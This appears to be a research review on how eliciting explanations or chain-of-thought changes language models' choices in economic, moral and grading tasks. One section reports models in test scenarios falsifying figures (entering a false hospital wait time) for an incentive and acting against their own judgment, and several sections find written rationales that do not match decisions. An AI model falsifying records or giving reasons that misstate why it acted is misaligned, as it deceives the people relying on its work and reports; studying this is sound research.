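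A discount rate is meaningless if choices don't trade money against delay. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, and this share hardly changed as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. When both rewards arrived at the same time, it chose the larger one 74% of the time, so it could compare amounts but appeared to ignore them when the dates differed. Goli and Singh therefore estimated no discount rate for it. The problem persists in newer models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) fitted the probability of waiting as a function of delay and premium, and for most models, including several with thinking switched on, it did not vary in the way discounting requires.

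### What the two prompts changed besides the reasons

The experiment can't separate the effect of stating considerations from the effect of calculating, because the prompt "Think step by step, and explain your decision" also encourages arithmetic. A model that works out how much interest 3,000 tokens represents may become more patient for that reason alone.

Goli and Singh also obtained the final choice differently in the two conditions. In the choice-only condition, GPT-4 answered with a single digit, and that was its final choice. An explanation is harder to process automatically, so they followed it with a second query asking GPT-4 to pick option (1) or (2). If the explanation had reached a clear conclusion, GPT-4 probably just repeated it. But if GPT-4 had written that the decision depended on one's circumstances, the second query forced it to make a choice it had avoided at first.

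A smaller difference between the conditions was in the models' first reply, which Goli and Singh wrote themselves to stop the models from objecting that they have no preferences. In one condition the reply was a promise to choose an option, and in the other it was a promise to explain and then choose. The second version probably helped to put the reasons before the choice, but it also meant that the model read a promise to explain, presented as its own words, in addition to the instruction to explain.

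### The lists mostly gave reasons for not waiting

Goli and Singh translated the explanations into English and used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. They labelled the themes risk and uncertainty, investment and opportunity cost, and urgent needs. All three are familiar reasons for taking money sooner, because the later payment might not arrive, the early tokens could earn a return, and the need might be pressing. Yet GPT-4 became more willing to wait when it wrote about them.

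As the interest on offer rose, GPT-4 chose to wait more often, but it wrote less about opportunity cost and more about urgent needs. Someone reading only the explanations might have concluded that it was becoming less patient. The topic model can't explain this mismatch, because it counts words regardless of how they are used. "I have no urgent need for the tokens" and "I need the tokens urgently" both count as urgency. Perhaps GPT-4 often raised an objection to waiting and then dismissed it. Whatever the cause, how often a theme comes up is a poor guide to how much it affects the choice.

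The lists did vary sensibly with the question. Risk and uncertainty came up more as the delay grew, for instance. Goli and Singh suggest using such patterns to generate hypotheses to test on people and advise against using GPT's answers to measure preferences directly, which seems right. They also describe the lists as showing which attributes matter for each decision, but that is harder to reconcile with their own finding that writing the list changed the decision.

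### The direction of the change depends on the model

We cannot conclude that explanations make models patient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and money later to two versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They then varied the later amount in each question, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model switched from taking the money now to waiting.

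Without an explanation, the smaller model switched to the later reward on 26 of the 27 questions once the amount was large enough. When it reasoned first, it switched on only 10. On the others, it repeated a stock argument about immediate access and liquidity, however large the later reward became. It preferred $31 today to a guaranteed $620 in a week. Reasoning first increased the larger model's switches from 8 to 12. Asking for reasons made the smaller model less responsive to money, the opposite of what Goli and Singh found in GPT-4.

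The mean discount rate can hide this, because it leaves out the questions with no switching point, where the model took the sooner money however large the later amount offered. Among the questions where Rios-Sialer and colleagues did find a switching point, the smaller model's mean discount rate fell from 0.076 to 0.043 per day when it reasoned first, which makes it look more patient.

They also found choices that contradicted the reasons given just before them. Answering as a patient with heroin addiction, the smaller model wrote that it would prefer $14 today, explained why, and then chose to wait for $280. In another case, it gave almost the same argument for taking $47 now at two points in the search, but took the $47 when the later reward was $924 and waited when it was $925. An extra dollar can't matter that much, so this looks like noise in the final step rather than a result of how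 the model weighs the rewards. Such noise can easily mislead a search for a switching point, because one stray answer sends it towards the wrong amounts.

Other recent tests of patience have no choice-only condition. *EconEvals* (2025) estimates the interest rate that best describes each model's choices between $100 now and more later, for models up to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Its prompt tells the model to "Think through your decision-making process and explain why you settled on this choice". The rates therefore describe models that explain their choices, and Goli and Singh's results suggest that they may not apply to models that reply with only a letter.

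### Steadier choices and different weights in four small models

The most direct evidence on whether the weight a model gives to each consideration changes, or only the noise in its choices, comes from a choice between investments. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, described each investment by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. They estimated how strongly each model dislikes risk, along with a separate scale parameter that plays the role of $1/\mu$, so a higher scale means steadier choices. They also estimated position bias, the tendency to favour the first option (or the second, if the number is negative). For four small open models, they repeated the estimates after instructing the models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

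| Model | Scale | Risk aversion | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 | 0.17 → 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 | 0.38 → 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 | 0.72 → 2.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 | 0.30 → −1.14 |

The scale rose in all four models, although barely in Gemma, which means their choices became steadier. Risk aversion also changed in all four, falling by more than 40% in two and rising by about a quarter in the other two.

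The rise in the scale may not mean that the models would repeat their choices more often. For open models, Buchanan and Foster's method reads the scores from which the model computes the probability of each letter. Once a model has written an explanation that ends in favour of option A, it will usually give A a very high probability, even though it might have written an explanation in favour of B on another run. If the estimates with reasoning rest on scores read after a single explanation, they measure how strongly the model favours an option after that explanation, not how often it would choose that option across runs.

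The position bias grew in size in all four models, even in proportion to the scale, and in Qwen it switched to the second option. This is the strangest result, because an option's position isn't a reason to choose it, and listing the merits of two investments ought to make a model rely on position less. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the explanations may rationalise the bias rather than correct it. A model that leans slightly towards the first option may begin by listing that option's advantages, and the list may then influence its choice.

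The bias might not show in ordinary use. When these and other models answered directly, position never decided the choice if one investment was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the two options were about equally good for the model. Swapping the order therefore matters most for near-ties, where elicitation effects are also easiest to detect.

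### Gambles with one sentence of explanation, or some mathematics

Ge and colleagues ran their gambling experiment on 20 models. Seven were commercial, including GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The rest were open models and partly trained versions of them.

The gambles came from three pairs. In one, the model could take an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. The gamble has the higher expected payoff, at 4,000, though many people would prefer the certain sum. Each pair also appeared as losses and with the options swapped. Some questions gave the probabilities, while others gave a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs from which the model had to judge the odds. Each question asked for either the letter of the chosen option alone, the letter with one brief sentence of explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues put the resulting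 324 questions to each model 10 times.

They compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. For most conversational models, the one-sentence explanation brought choices closer to this agent's, and the mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. Both kinds of explanation, however, moved Claude Haiku 4.5's choices further from the agent's.

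Four of the seven reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 7B Think and Qwen2.5-Math 7B) were strongly stable across the three instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted in the same way as the conversational models. Qwen3 30B Thinking and Olmo 3 32B Think made the same choices with a one-sentence explanation as with none, but changed significantly when they had to explain mathematically. The finding that most reasoning models were stable applies only to these gambles.

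Ge and colleagues also score each model's consistency. For each question, they calculate how often the model chose a given option under each of the three instructions, and take the gap between the highest and lowest rates. Consistency is one minus the average gap. A model that picks the gamble in 90%, 60% and 70% of runs on one question has a gap of 30 points and a consistency of 0.7 on that question.

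This score partly measures noise. With 10 runs per instruction, a model that chooses at random will show an average gap of about 27 points even though the instruction has no effect on it, while a model that picks the same option 99% of the time will show a gap of about 3 points. Reasoning models make steadier choices, so they would look more consistent on this measure even if explanations affected neither group.

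### Why most reasoning models barely moved

Most reasoning models may have changed little because they had already weighed the gambles before replying. Results from pairs of open models that differ mainly in training fit this explanation. Ge and colleagues summarised each model's choices with a few parameters, including its attitude to risk (1 is neutral, and lower values mean more caution about gains) and its decisiveness, which again works like $1/\mu$. They limited decisiveness to between 0.01, which amounts to choosing at random, and 1,000. The table shows their estimates for gambles with stated probabilities.

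| Model | Attitude to risk | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 0.84 | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, reasoning | 0.85 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B, conversational | 0.94 | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 0.87 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 0.88 | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1.33 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In each of the two Qwen pairs, the models have nearly the same attitude to risk but differ vastly in decisiveness. Most of the contrast between the two kinds of model therefore seems to be in how noisy their choices are. That would also account for why an explanation has so little effect on a reasoning model. If the model already strongly favors one option, a moderate change in a weight won't alter its answer.

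Olmo is an apparent exception because its estimated attitude to risk goes from cautious to risk-seeking, but three pairs of gambles can't determine that attitude when choices are this steady. The estimate for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, which lies outside its own 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. Combined with the matching estimates of how the model treats probabilities, values of 0.87 and 1.33 both imply choosing the option with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs. GPT-5.1 could therefore switch from one value to the other when asked to explain itself without changing any of its answers. The reasoning models' choices are stable here, but this is rather little evidence about their weights.

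The gambles may also favour reasoning models. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives a definite result, and a model trained on mathematics will tend to treat that as the answer. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups. No similar calculation shows whether a permanent contract is worth £6,000 a year, so listing considerations might still change a reasoning model's choice between jobs, even if its choices between gambles are steady.

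The two reasoning models that changed only when they had to explain mathematically are harder to account for. If they had already done the mathematics, a request for it should have made no difference. Ge and colleagues limited replies to 1,024 tokens and left out any without a valid choice, so longer explanations may have changed which runs they counted. A model may also calculate differently when it must present an explanation than when it only has to give an answer.

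It is also unclear whether the explanations in this experiment came before the choices. All the instructions mention the letter first, which suggests that the models answered before explaining, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the two orders. If the letter did come first, the changes in conversational models must come from the instruction to explain rather than the explanation itself. That would also help explain why asking for mathematics did so little good, since the models would have done the calculation after choosing.

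## Trolley problems answered before and after the reasoning

The experiment with gambles did not separate explanations written before a choice from those written after it. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested both orders in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, using moral dilemmas instead of money. They gave models 640 versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must decide who lives when not everyone can be saved. In these versions, a self-driving car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two groups, and the model says which group the car should save.

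Each group has one to five members, and the groups vary by age, gender, social status and fitness. A model might have to choose between a boy and an elderly man, or between one doctor and five criminals. In the reason-first condition, the model wrote step-by-step reasoning and then answered A or B. In the answer-first condition, it answered and then wrote its reasoning. Samway and colleagues gave most models each dilemma five times in each order, and repeated a request up to ten times if the reply didn't fit the format.

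The two prompts also used different headings for the reasoning, "Scratchpad" when it came first and "Reasoning" when it came after the decision. Samway and colleagues changed the heading because the models overwhelmingly wrote the scratchpad first even when the prompt placed it below the decision. The new heading may have had a small effect of its own.

### Sixteen kinds of reason and two scores

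Samway and colleagues read roughly 100 responses and then listed 16 kinds of reason that models give. Eight are consequentialist, meaning they are based on an action's outcomes. Examples are saving the most lives and saving the person likely to live longest. The other eight are deontological, meaning they are based on duties, rights or rules. They include treating everyone as morally equal, protecting the vulnerable and picking at random.

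Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the judge. It read each piece of reasoning without the decision and picked the labels that applied, most relevant first. Two graduate students labelled some responses by hand as a check. About 85% of the judge's labels matched theirs, and the judge found about 86% of the labels they had assigned. However, one student labelled only 64 responses and the other only 8, all reason-first. The judge could be better or worse at labelling explanations written after a decision, which would distort a comparison between the two orders.

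Samway and colleagues calculated two scores:

- **Utility** measures how far a model favours the larger group when the groups differ in size. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, one that always saves the smaller group scores 0, and one that tosses a coin scores about 0.5.
- **The CD gap** is the proportion of consequentialist reasons minus the proportion of deontological ones. It runs from −1, when every reason is deontological, to +1, when every reason is consequentialist. A response's first label counts fully, its second counts half, its third a third, and so on.

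### Fewer appeals to outcomes, more people saved

The table shows both scores averaged across models, for all the dilemmas and for each of the four features that varied between groups.

| Dilemmas | CD gap, answer first | CD gap, reasons first | Utility, answer first | Utility, reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.230 | 0.052 | 0.641 | 0.792 |
| Age | 0.576 | 0.364 | 0.610 | 0.783 |
| Gender | −0.003 | −0.143 | 0.672 | 0.820 |
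| Social status | 0.103 | −0.042 | 0.632 | 0.769 |
| Fitness | 0.243 | 0.028 | 0.648 | 0.795 |

If almost every reason was either consequentialist or deontological, about 62% were consequentialist when the model answered first and 53% when it reasoned first. Reasons written before the decision were less consequentialist than those written after it, but a slight majority were still consequentialist. This description is more accurate than Samway and colleagues' conclusion that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles.

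In all four kinds of dilemma, the models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first. Someone who read only the rationales would conclude the opposite, that reasoning first makes the models give less weight to outcomes, so the rationales are a poor guide to how asking for reasoning changed the decisions.

One reason for the mismatch is that a deontological premise can support a consequentialist choice. Samway and colleagues classify "treat all individuals as morally equal" as deontological, but if every life counts equally, five lives count for more than one. In the reason-first condition, models that gave this reason more often also tended to have higher utility.

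The two scores also cover different dilemmas. Utility uses only those with groups of unequal size, while the CD gap also includes dilemmas such as one boy against one elderly man, where counting lives doesn't help. A model that reasons first can write that both lives have equal value and then pick one arbitrarily. In one example, a model wrote that it had no justifiable reason to prefer two women to two criminals, and chose the criminals because they came first. A model that has already picked the boy has to give a reason that favours him, and the obvious one is that he has longer to live. Answering before or after reasoning could therefore change the reasons a model gives when the groups are equal, but we couldn't infer from that change how much the number of lives counts when they are unequal.

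It is also unclear whether utility rose because the models gave more weight to the number of lives. Samway and colleagues showed each pair of groups in both orders and found that models whose choices depended on the order had lower utility. That makes sense, since a model that always answers A saves the larger group half the time. Suppose that a proportion $q$ of a model's decisions depend only on position or chance, and that it saves the larger group in all the others. Its utility is then

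$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

A utility of 0.641 corresponds to $q = 72\%$, and 0.792 to $q = 42\%$. Reasoning first could therefore have produced the whole increase by making position matter less, without changing how the models weigh lives against age or status. As with discount rates, the change could reflect either different weights or steadier choices.

Samway and colleagues suggest that models which answer first may rely more on associations from training, such as those between demographic groups and social worth, and then construct consequentialist justifications. This is plausible, but these averages would look much the same if the models favored an option because of its position and then justified the choice.

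### Reasons that correlate with decisions

Samway and colleagues calculated how strongly the frequency of each kind of reason correlated with utility across models. The correlations were generally much stronger when the reasons came before the decision. They say they cannot establish causality, but they think the pattern suggests that a chain of thought reflects a model's moral decision-making more faithfully than an explanation written afterwards.

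But we would see the same correlation if the reasoning *changed* the decision. Suppose a model usually saves the doctor when it answers directly, but saves the five criminals after writing that the number of lives matters most. The reason then correlates perfectly with the decision, but it doesn't explain why the model saves the doctor when it answers directly.

Post-hoc reasoning could also produce the correlation, since a model that already leans towards saving the larger group may write about the number of lives because of that leaning.

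The correlation also has a statistical problem, because each data point is a whole model. It shows that models which often mention the number of lives tend to save more lives, but not that a mention in one response goes with the decision in that response. In one reason-first response, a model choosing between five men and five homeless people wrote that it might be slightly preferable to save the group of higher social standing, then saved the homeless people. The judge labelled this reasoning as picking at random and saving the underprivileged, although the reasoning had leaned towards saving the other group.

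A better test would measure how well the reasons a model writes in the reason-first condition predict its decisions in a choice-only condition. Samway and colleagues can't run this test on their data because none of their conditions produced only a decision. Even the answer-first prompt asked for an explanation.

Samway and colleagues had no choice-only condition. The closest was a test of six reasoning models, which were asked only for a decision but wrote long deliberations anyway. Each was compared with a similar ordinary model that reasoned first because the prompt told it to. Utility was higher in all six reasoning models, by between 0.02 and 0.29. The CD gap was also higher in five of the six, so their reasons were usually more consequentialist. The comparison between answering before and after the reasoning also found more people saved, but there the reasons moved in the opposite direction.

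### Thinking switched on and off in five newer models

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) made a similar comparison on more recent models, changing only the setting that turns their deliberation on or off. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, pairs of paraphrases, and sets of three scenarios that differed only in someone's nationality, race or similar details. Each model judged every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur took the majority verdict. The models also named the ethical framework behind each verdict, choosing from six options such as utilitarian and deontological.

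| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

These verdicts changed much less than those in the older experiments, but what counted as "thinking" varied widely between models. Claude wrote only 33 tokens on average, about a sentence or two, so its 1% is weak evidence of what longer deliberation would do. Gemini's thinking was set to "minimal" even in the instant mode, so its comparison is between a little thinking and slightly more.

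The prompt asked for a verdict, then a confidence rating and a framework, and then two or three sentences of reasoning, so the instant mode was an answer-first condition, not a choice-only one. The thinking mode added deliberation before the answer.

Madur concludes that thinking changes the stated framework more often than the verdict. The framework did change more often in all five models, but some of that difference probably comes from noise. When a model judged the same scenario three times in the same mode, its verdicts varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios and its framework labels on 4 to 22. A choice among six labels also leaves more room for change than a choice between two verdicts. The data contain no comparison between one set of instant-mode majorities and another, so it is hard to tell how many framework changes are due to thinking.

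Thinking also seemed to bring the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they disagreed in instant mode. The average number of model pairs that agreed, out of ten, rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Madur warns that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the study's many comparisons. The result is also doubtful because Madur selected these scenarios for their disagreement. Some of that disagreement must have been chance, so agreement would tend to rise in any second run, even without thinking. For the same reason, agreement would tend to fall on the other 79 scenarios, where it had been perfect, and it did fall slightly.

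The result closest to a decision weight is how often the verdict depended on demographic details. DeepSeek's verdict depended on them in three of ten sets in instant mode and in one of ten with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two sets to one. This could mean that deliberation lowers the weight the models give to race or nationality, but in two of the three models the whole effect comes from a single set.

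### Value surveys with and without a chain of thought

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, measured how sensitive models are to context, which is closer to a decision weight than a count of changed verdicts. They gave models questions based on the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's beliefs, and converted the answers into scores on ten values, such as achievement, tradition and security. Unlike Samway and colleagues, they included a condition without written reasoning, and compared these direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought.

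The chain of thought raised the average score for hedonism by 0.056 and for achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. These changes are small compared with the differences between groups of people, whose scores for stimulation range from near 0 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues describe an overall shift towards conservation and self-enhancement, although power, which fell, is usually counted as a self-enhancement value.

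Zhang and colleagues also varied the situation in the prompt, for example by adding economic hardship or a risk to the community, and recorded how far each value shifted. The overall size of these shifts fell from 1.58 without a chain of thought to 1.39 with one. They call this an 8% drop, but it is 12%, which matches the factor of 0.88 in their own model.

With chain of thought, sensitivity to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, while sensitivity to risk rose by 13%. If chain of thought had only made the models less responsive in general, all four should have fallen by a similar proportion. Risk therefore seems to have gained weight relative to the other features. A model that writes about what could go wrong is likely to mention risk, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether this explains the increase.

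### Moral reasoning against an equally long restatement

Unlike a model that answers directly, a model that reasons first has written out moral considerations and a few hundred extra tokens. The extra tokens give it more computation before it answers and may repeat facts from the prompt. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) separated the effect of the moral content from that of the extra tokens by comparing moral reasoning with a non-moral writing task of the same length.

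The scenarios give the model an incentive to break a norm. In one, the model plays Dana, who works in a hospital office. The average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes, but the hospital gets a bonus if it is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model can enter the true figure, enter 29 minutes or ask for an extension. Each scenario also has an otherwise identical version without the incentive.

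OLMo-3 7B, a small open model, entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when it replied with only a letter, but when asked in a separate conversation what Dana should do, it consistently chose the honest entry. Reblitz-Richardson reports that OLMo took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the scenarios selected for study.

Part of this gap arises because OLMo wrote out its reasons before it judged but not before it acted. The probability of the norm-breaking option was 18 percentage points higher when it acted than when it judged. When it gave its judgment as a single letter too, without written reasons, the difference on the same 136 scenarios was 8.4 points, less than half as large, though some other details of the measurement also changed.

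Reblitz-Richardson then had the model write up to 512 tokens before it *acted*. In one condition, the model reasoned about what was at stake, and in the other, it restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. In both, Reblitz-Richardson then forced an answer and measured the probability of each option. The test covered OLMo and Llama 3.1 8B, the two of the study's five models that showed a clear gap between acting and judging. The table shows the difference in the probability of breaking the norm, in percentage points.

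| Comparison | OLMo-3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning minus restatement | −7.7 | −35.0 |
| Moral reasoning minus a restatement cut off early | −11.2 | −32.0 |
| Restatement cut off early minus full restatement | +3.4 | −3.0 (not significant) |
| Up to 64 tokens of moral reasoning minus restatement | +2.4 (not significant) | −20.5 |
| Restatement with the norm named minus restatement | −2.5 | not tested |

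Both models were less likely to break the norm after moral reasoning than after an equally long restatement, so the content of the text mattered. OLMo finished its moral reasoning within the limit in only 8% of runs, and the interruption could itself have changed its answer. The cut-off restatement controls for this. Interruption made OLMo more likely to break the norm, so it can't explain the result. Llama finished in 90% of runs, which is one reason not to compare the size of the effect between the two models.

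Asking a model to consider the stakes hints that the choice is a moral one, which the restatement task doesn't do. In OLMo, 64 tokens of moral reasoning had no detectable effect, which suggests that the hint isn't enough on its own. In Llama, even the short version had a large effect, so the hint may explain more of the effect there.

### Naming the norm, and writing anything at all

Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of the effect came from merely mentioning a norm by adding a sentence to the start of OLMo's restatement that began "The norm at stake here is". This lowered the probability of breaking the norm by 2.5 points, which is about a third of the effect of moral reasoning, though that share is a rough estimate with an interval from 18% to 64%. This condition is the closest in these moral experiments to a list of considerations, because it states one without reasoning about it. A bare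 list might therefore change a choice in the same direction as a full chain of thought, but by less.

The comparison with a restatement isolates the moral content, but it leaves out whatever writing *any* text does compared with replying with a letter. We can estimate this from the other figures. After moral reasoning, OLMo's average probability of breaking the norm was 72% of its level after the restatement. Since the difference was 7.7 points, the restatement level must have been about

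$$\frac{7.7}{1 - 0.72} \approx 27.5\%$$

and the level after moral reasoning about 20%. When OLMo replied with only a letter, the probability was 44% on nearly the same scenarios. The neutral restatement therefore seems to have lowered it by about 16 points, and the moral content by only about 8 more.

This estimate probably exaggerates the effect of the restatement. Reblitz-Richardson selected scenarios partly because OLMo often broke the norm in them when it gave only a letter, so almost any change of procedure would tend to lower the rate. But the rate also fell after a restatement in the twins, from 28% to about 19%. A researcher who compared moral reasoning only with a letter-only answer could easily attribute to the moral considerations a change that came mostly from writing something first.

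### More weight on the norm, or less on the incentive

Moral reasoning could reduce norm-breaking by giving less weight to the incentive or more weight to the norm. The twins contain no incentive, yet moral reasoning lowered norm-breaking in them too, by 5.2 points in OLMo and 20.8 in Llama, so a lower weight on the incentive can't be the whole explanation.

In Llama, the same calculation as above gives the following approximate probabilities of breaking the norm:

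| | After a restatement | After moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| With the incentive | 50% | 15% |
| Without the incentive | 31% | 10% |

The incentive raised norm-breaking by about 19 points after a restatement and by only 5 after moral reasoning. A general shift towards the norm could explain the smaller gap, even if the weight on the incentive didn't change, because moral reasoning cut norm-breaking by roughly the same proportion with and without the incentive. It left 30% of the norm-breaking in one case and 32% in the other. For OLMo, 72% and 73% remained. Reblitz-Richardson added this analysis of proportions after seeing the results, and it can't rule out a smaller additional effect on the weight given to the incentive.

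### When following the rule harms someone

In most of these scenarios, the option that follows the norm is also the least harmful, so moral reasoning might be steering the models towards the norm or away from harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore built another 264 scenarios in which the two conflict. In each, a written rule requires approval before an action, but waiting for it lets an absent third party suffer a loss. The model can follow the rule, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but comes too late to help.

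Moral reasoning made OLMo 7.6 points less likely to protect the third party than a restatement did, and 12.3 points more likely to follow the rule. Llama became 5.0 points less likely to protect the third party, but it mostly switched to contacting the approver. The effect on Llama was about a seventh as large as in the original scenarios, perhaps because harm to the third party partly offset the rule. The two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, so this explanation is uncertain.

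In these scenarios, reasoning first made the models less likely to prevent a loss, whereas the trolley experiment might suggest that it leads models to choose better outcomes for more people. Perhaps a written rule gains weight when a model has to write down its reasons, because the rule sounds like an especially good reason. But "someone will be harmed" is also easy to write, so the ease of stating a consideration can't be the whole explanation.

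Reblitz-Richardson also ran these scenarios on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, first with its reasoning suppressed and then at its default setting. This is close to comparing choice-only and reason-first conditions, but without a restatement control. The model's choice differed between the two settings in 134 of the 258 scenarios with a usable answer (52%). It protected the third party in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and in 25% with it.

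Some of these changes must be noise. In two checks, the letter the model was forced to give without reasoning matched its own sampled answer in only 69% and 77% of scenarios, below the 80% threshold that Reblitz-Richardson had set in advance. But noise alone would produce about as many switches in each direction, and 42 of the 44 switches between breaking the rule and following it were towards following it.

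Reblitz-Richardson also asked GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning on, which action was right. In 25 of 31 clear cases, it judged the action it had chosen after reasoning to be right, rather than the one it had chosen without. Because this judgment also came after reasoning, the agreement may only show that reasoning has a similar effect on what the model does and on what it judges to be right, not that the reasoned choice reflects the model's real values.

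## Scores and structured verdicts with the rationale first or last

Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so it is hard to check whether a model decides better when it reasons first. But developers also often use language models to grade summaries, conversations or other models' answers, and people can grade the same texts to provide an independent standard. If a model's scores move closer to people's when it writes its reasons, they have improved by that standard. They could also move further away, since chain of thought lowered accuracy on some of the tasks borrowed from psychology.

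### Four ways to ask for a score

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, ran an early test with GPT-3.5. Their main dataset, SummEval, contains 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each. Three crowd workers and two experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. GPT-3.5 rated each summary 20 times on each quality, and Chiang and Lee averaged the 20 ratings. They changed only the end of the prompt:

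- **Score only:** the prompt asks for "scores ONLY".
- **Open question:** the prompt asks, for example, how coherent the summary is, and doesn't restrict the form of the answer.
- **Score first:** the model gives a rating and then explains it.
- **Analysis first:** the model analyses the summary and then gives a rating.

The table shows how strongly the model's ratings correlated with people's average ratings.

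| Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.344 | 0.328 | 0.361 | 0.353 |
| Open question | 0.460 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.324 |
| Score first | 0.557 | 0.473 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Analysis first | 0.635 | 0.537 | 0.479 | 0.444 |

Analysing first brought the ratings closer to people's on all four qualities, but most of the improvement didn't depend on the analysis. When the model gave its score first, the explanation came too late to affect the rating, yet the correlation for coherence still rose by 0.213, almost three-quarters of the 0.291 gained by analysing first. The shares were similar for consistency and fluency, and the score-first prompt did better for relevance. Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better than the other. On a second dataset, of 360 conversational replies, the ratings from both orders again matched people's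 at least about as well as those from the score-only prompt.

Chiang and Lee suggest that a model which has to explain its rating picks one that is easy to explain, and that ratings close to people's are easier to explain. GPT-3.5's answers to the open-ended question cast some doubt on this. They were mostly bare numbers, like its answers when told to give only a score, but they agreed better with people's ratings on three of the four qualities. Some of the improvement may therefore come from dropping the "scores ONLY" wording.

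### Reasons first and harsher scores

A correlation doesn't measure the general level of the scores. If listing a summary's faults made the model lower every rating by one point, the correlation wouldn't change.

In *LLM as a Scorer*, Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024) measured score levels directly by having older OpenAI models rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, each with faults such as repetition or contradictions, from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The table gives average scores over 10 runs with one version of the output instructions.

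| Model | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

An elicitation effect measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next. With the June version of GPT-4, asking for reasons before the score raised it by about two points, while asking for them afterward made almost no difference, even though the reasons were similar. With the November version, asking for reasons raised the score by about a point, and the order hardly mattered. With different output instructions, asking for reasons after the score lowered it from 8.18 to 7.55.

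In a companion paper with much of the same text, *A Better LLM Evaluator for Text Generation*, Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024) connect the effect of order to how well models understand the rules in the prompt. One rule was to give the number of issues priority over their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules and rescored one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the conditions differed less. Perhaps writing the reasons first makes the faults easier to count, so that under this rule their number affects the score more. Chen and colleagues did not collect human ratings, so their results can't show whether the harsher scores were better.

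*Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation* (2023) also found that when ChatGPT gave its reasons first, its scores fell and it became a slightly worse grader. The proposed explanation is that the scores followed the reasons more than the text. The reasons were mostly negative and similar to each other, so the scores became lower and harder to tell apart.

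### Newer graders

More recent experiments give less support to writing reasons first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested GPT-4o and three small open models on pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. The models scored the answers from 1 to 9, and Wang and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A model that gave 6 a probability of 60% and 7 a probability of 40% would therefore score an answer 6.4. In 30 of 40 comparisons, these averages matched people's preferences more often when the model had not written an explanation first. When the models scored one answer at a time, leaving out the explanation raised agreement with people on the larger dataset from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o.

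Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to explanations narrowing the spread of probabilities. After writing an explanation for a 6, a model puts nearly all its probability on 6, so the mean no longer reflects that 7 was almost as likely. This may partly reconcile their result with that of Chiang and Lee, who averaged 20 ratings, each after its own analysis, instead of relying on a single explanation.

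Explanations mostly helped when the model had to name the better answer instead of scoring both. On one dataset, Prometheus 2 7B, a small model built for grading, agreed with people 75.4% of the time with an explanation and 33.4% without one. Small models seem to need some intermediate text to compare two answers directly.

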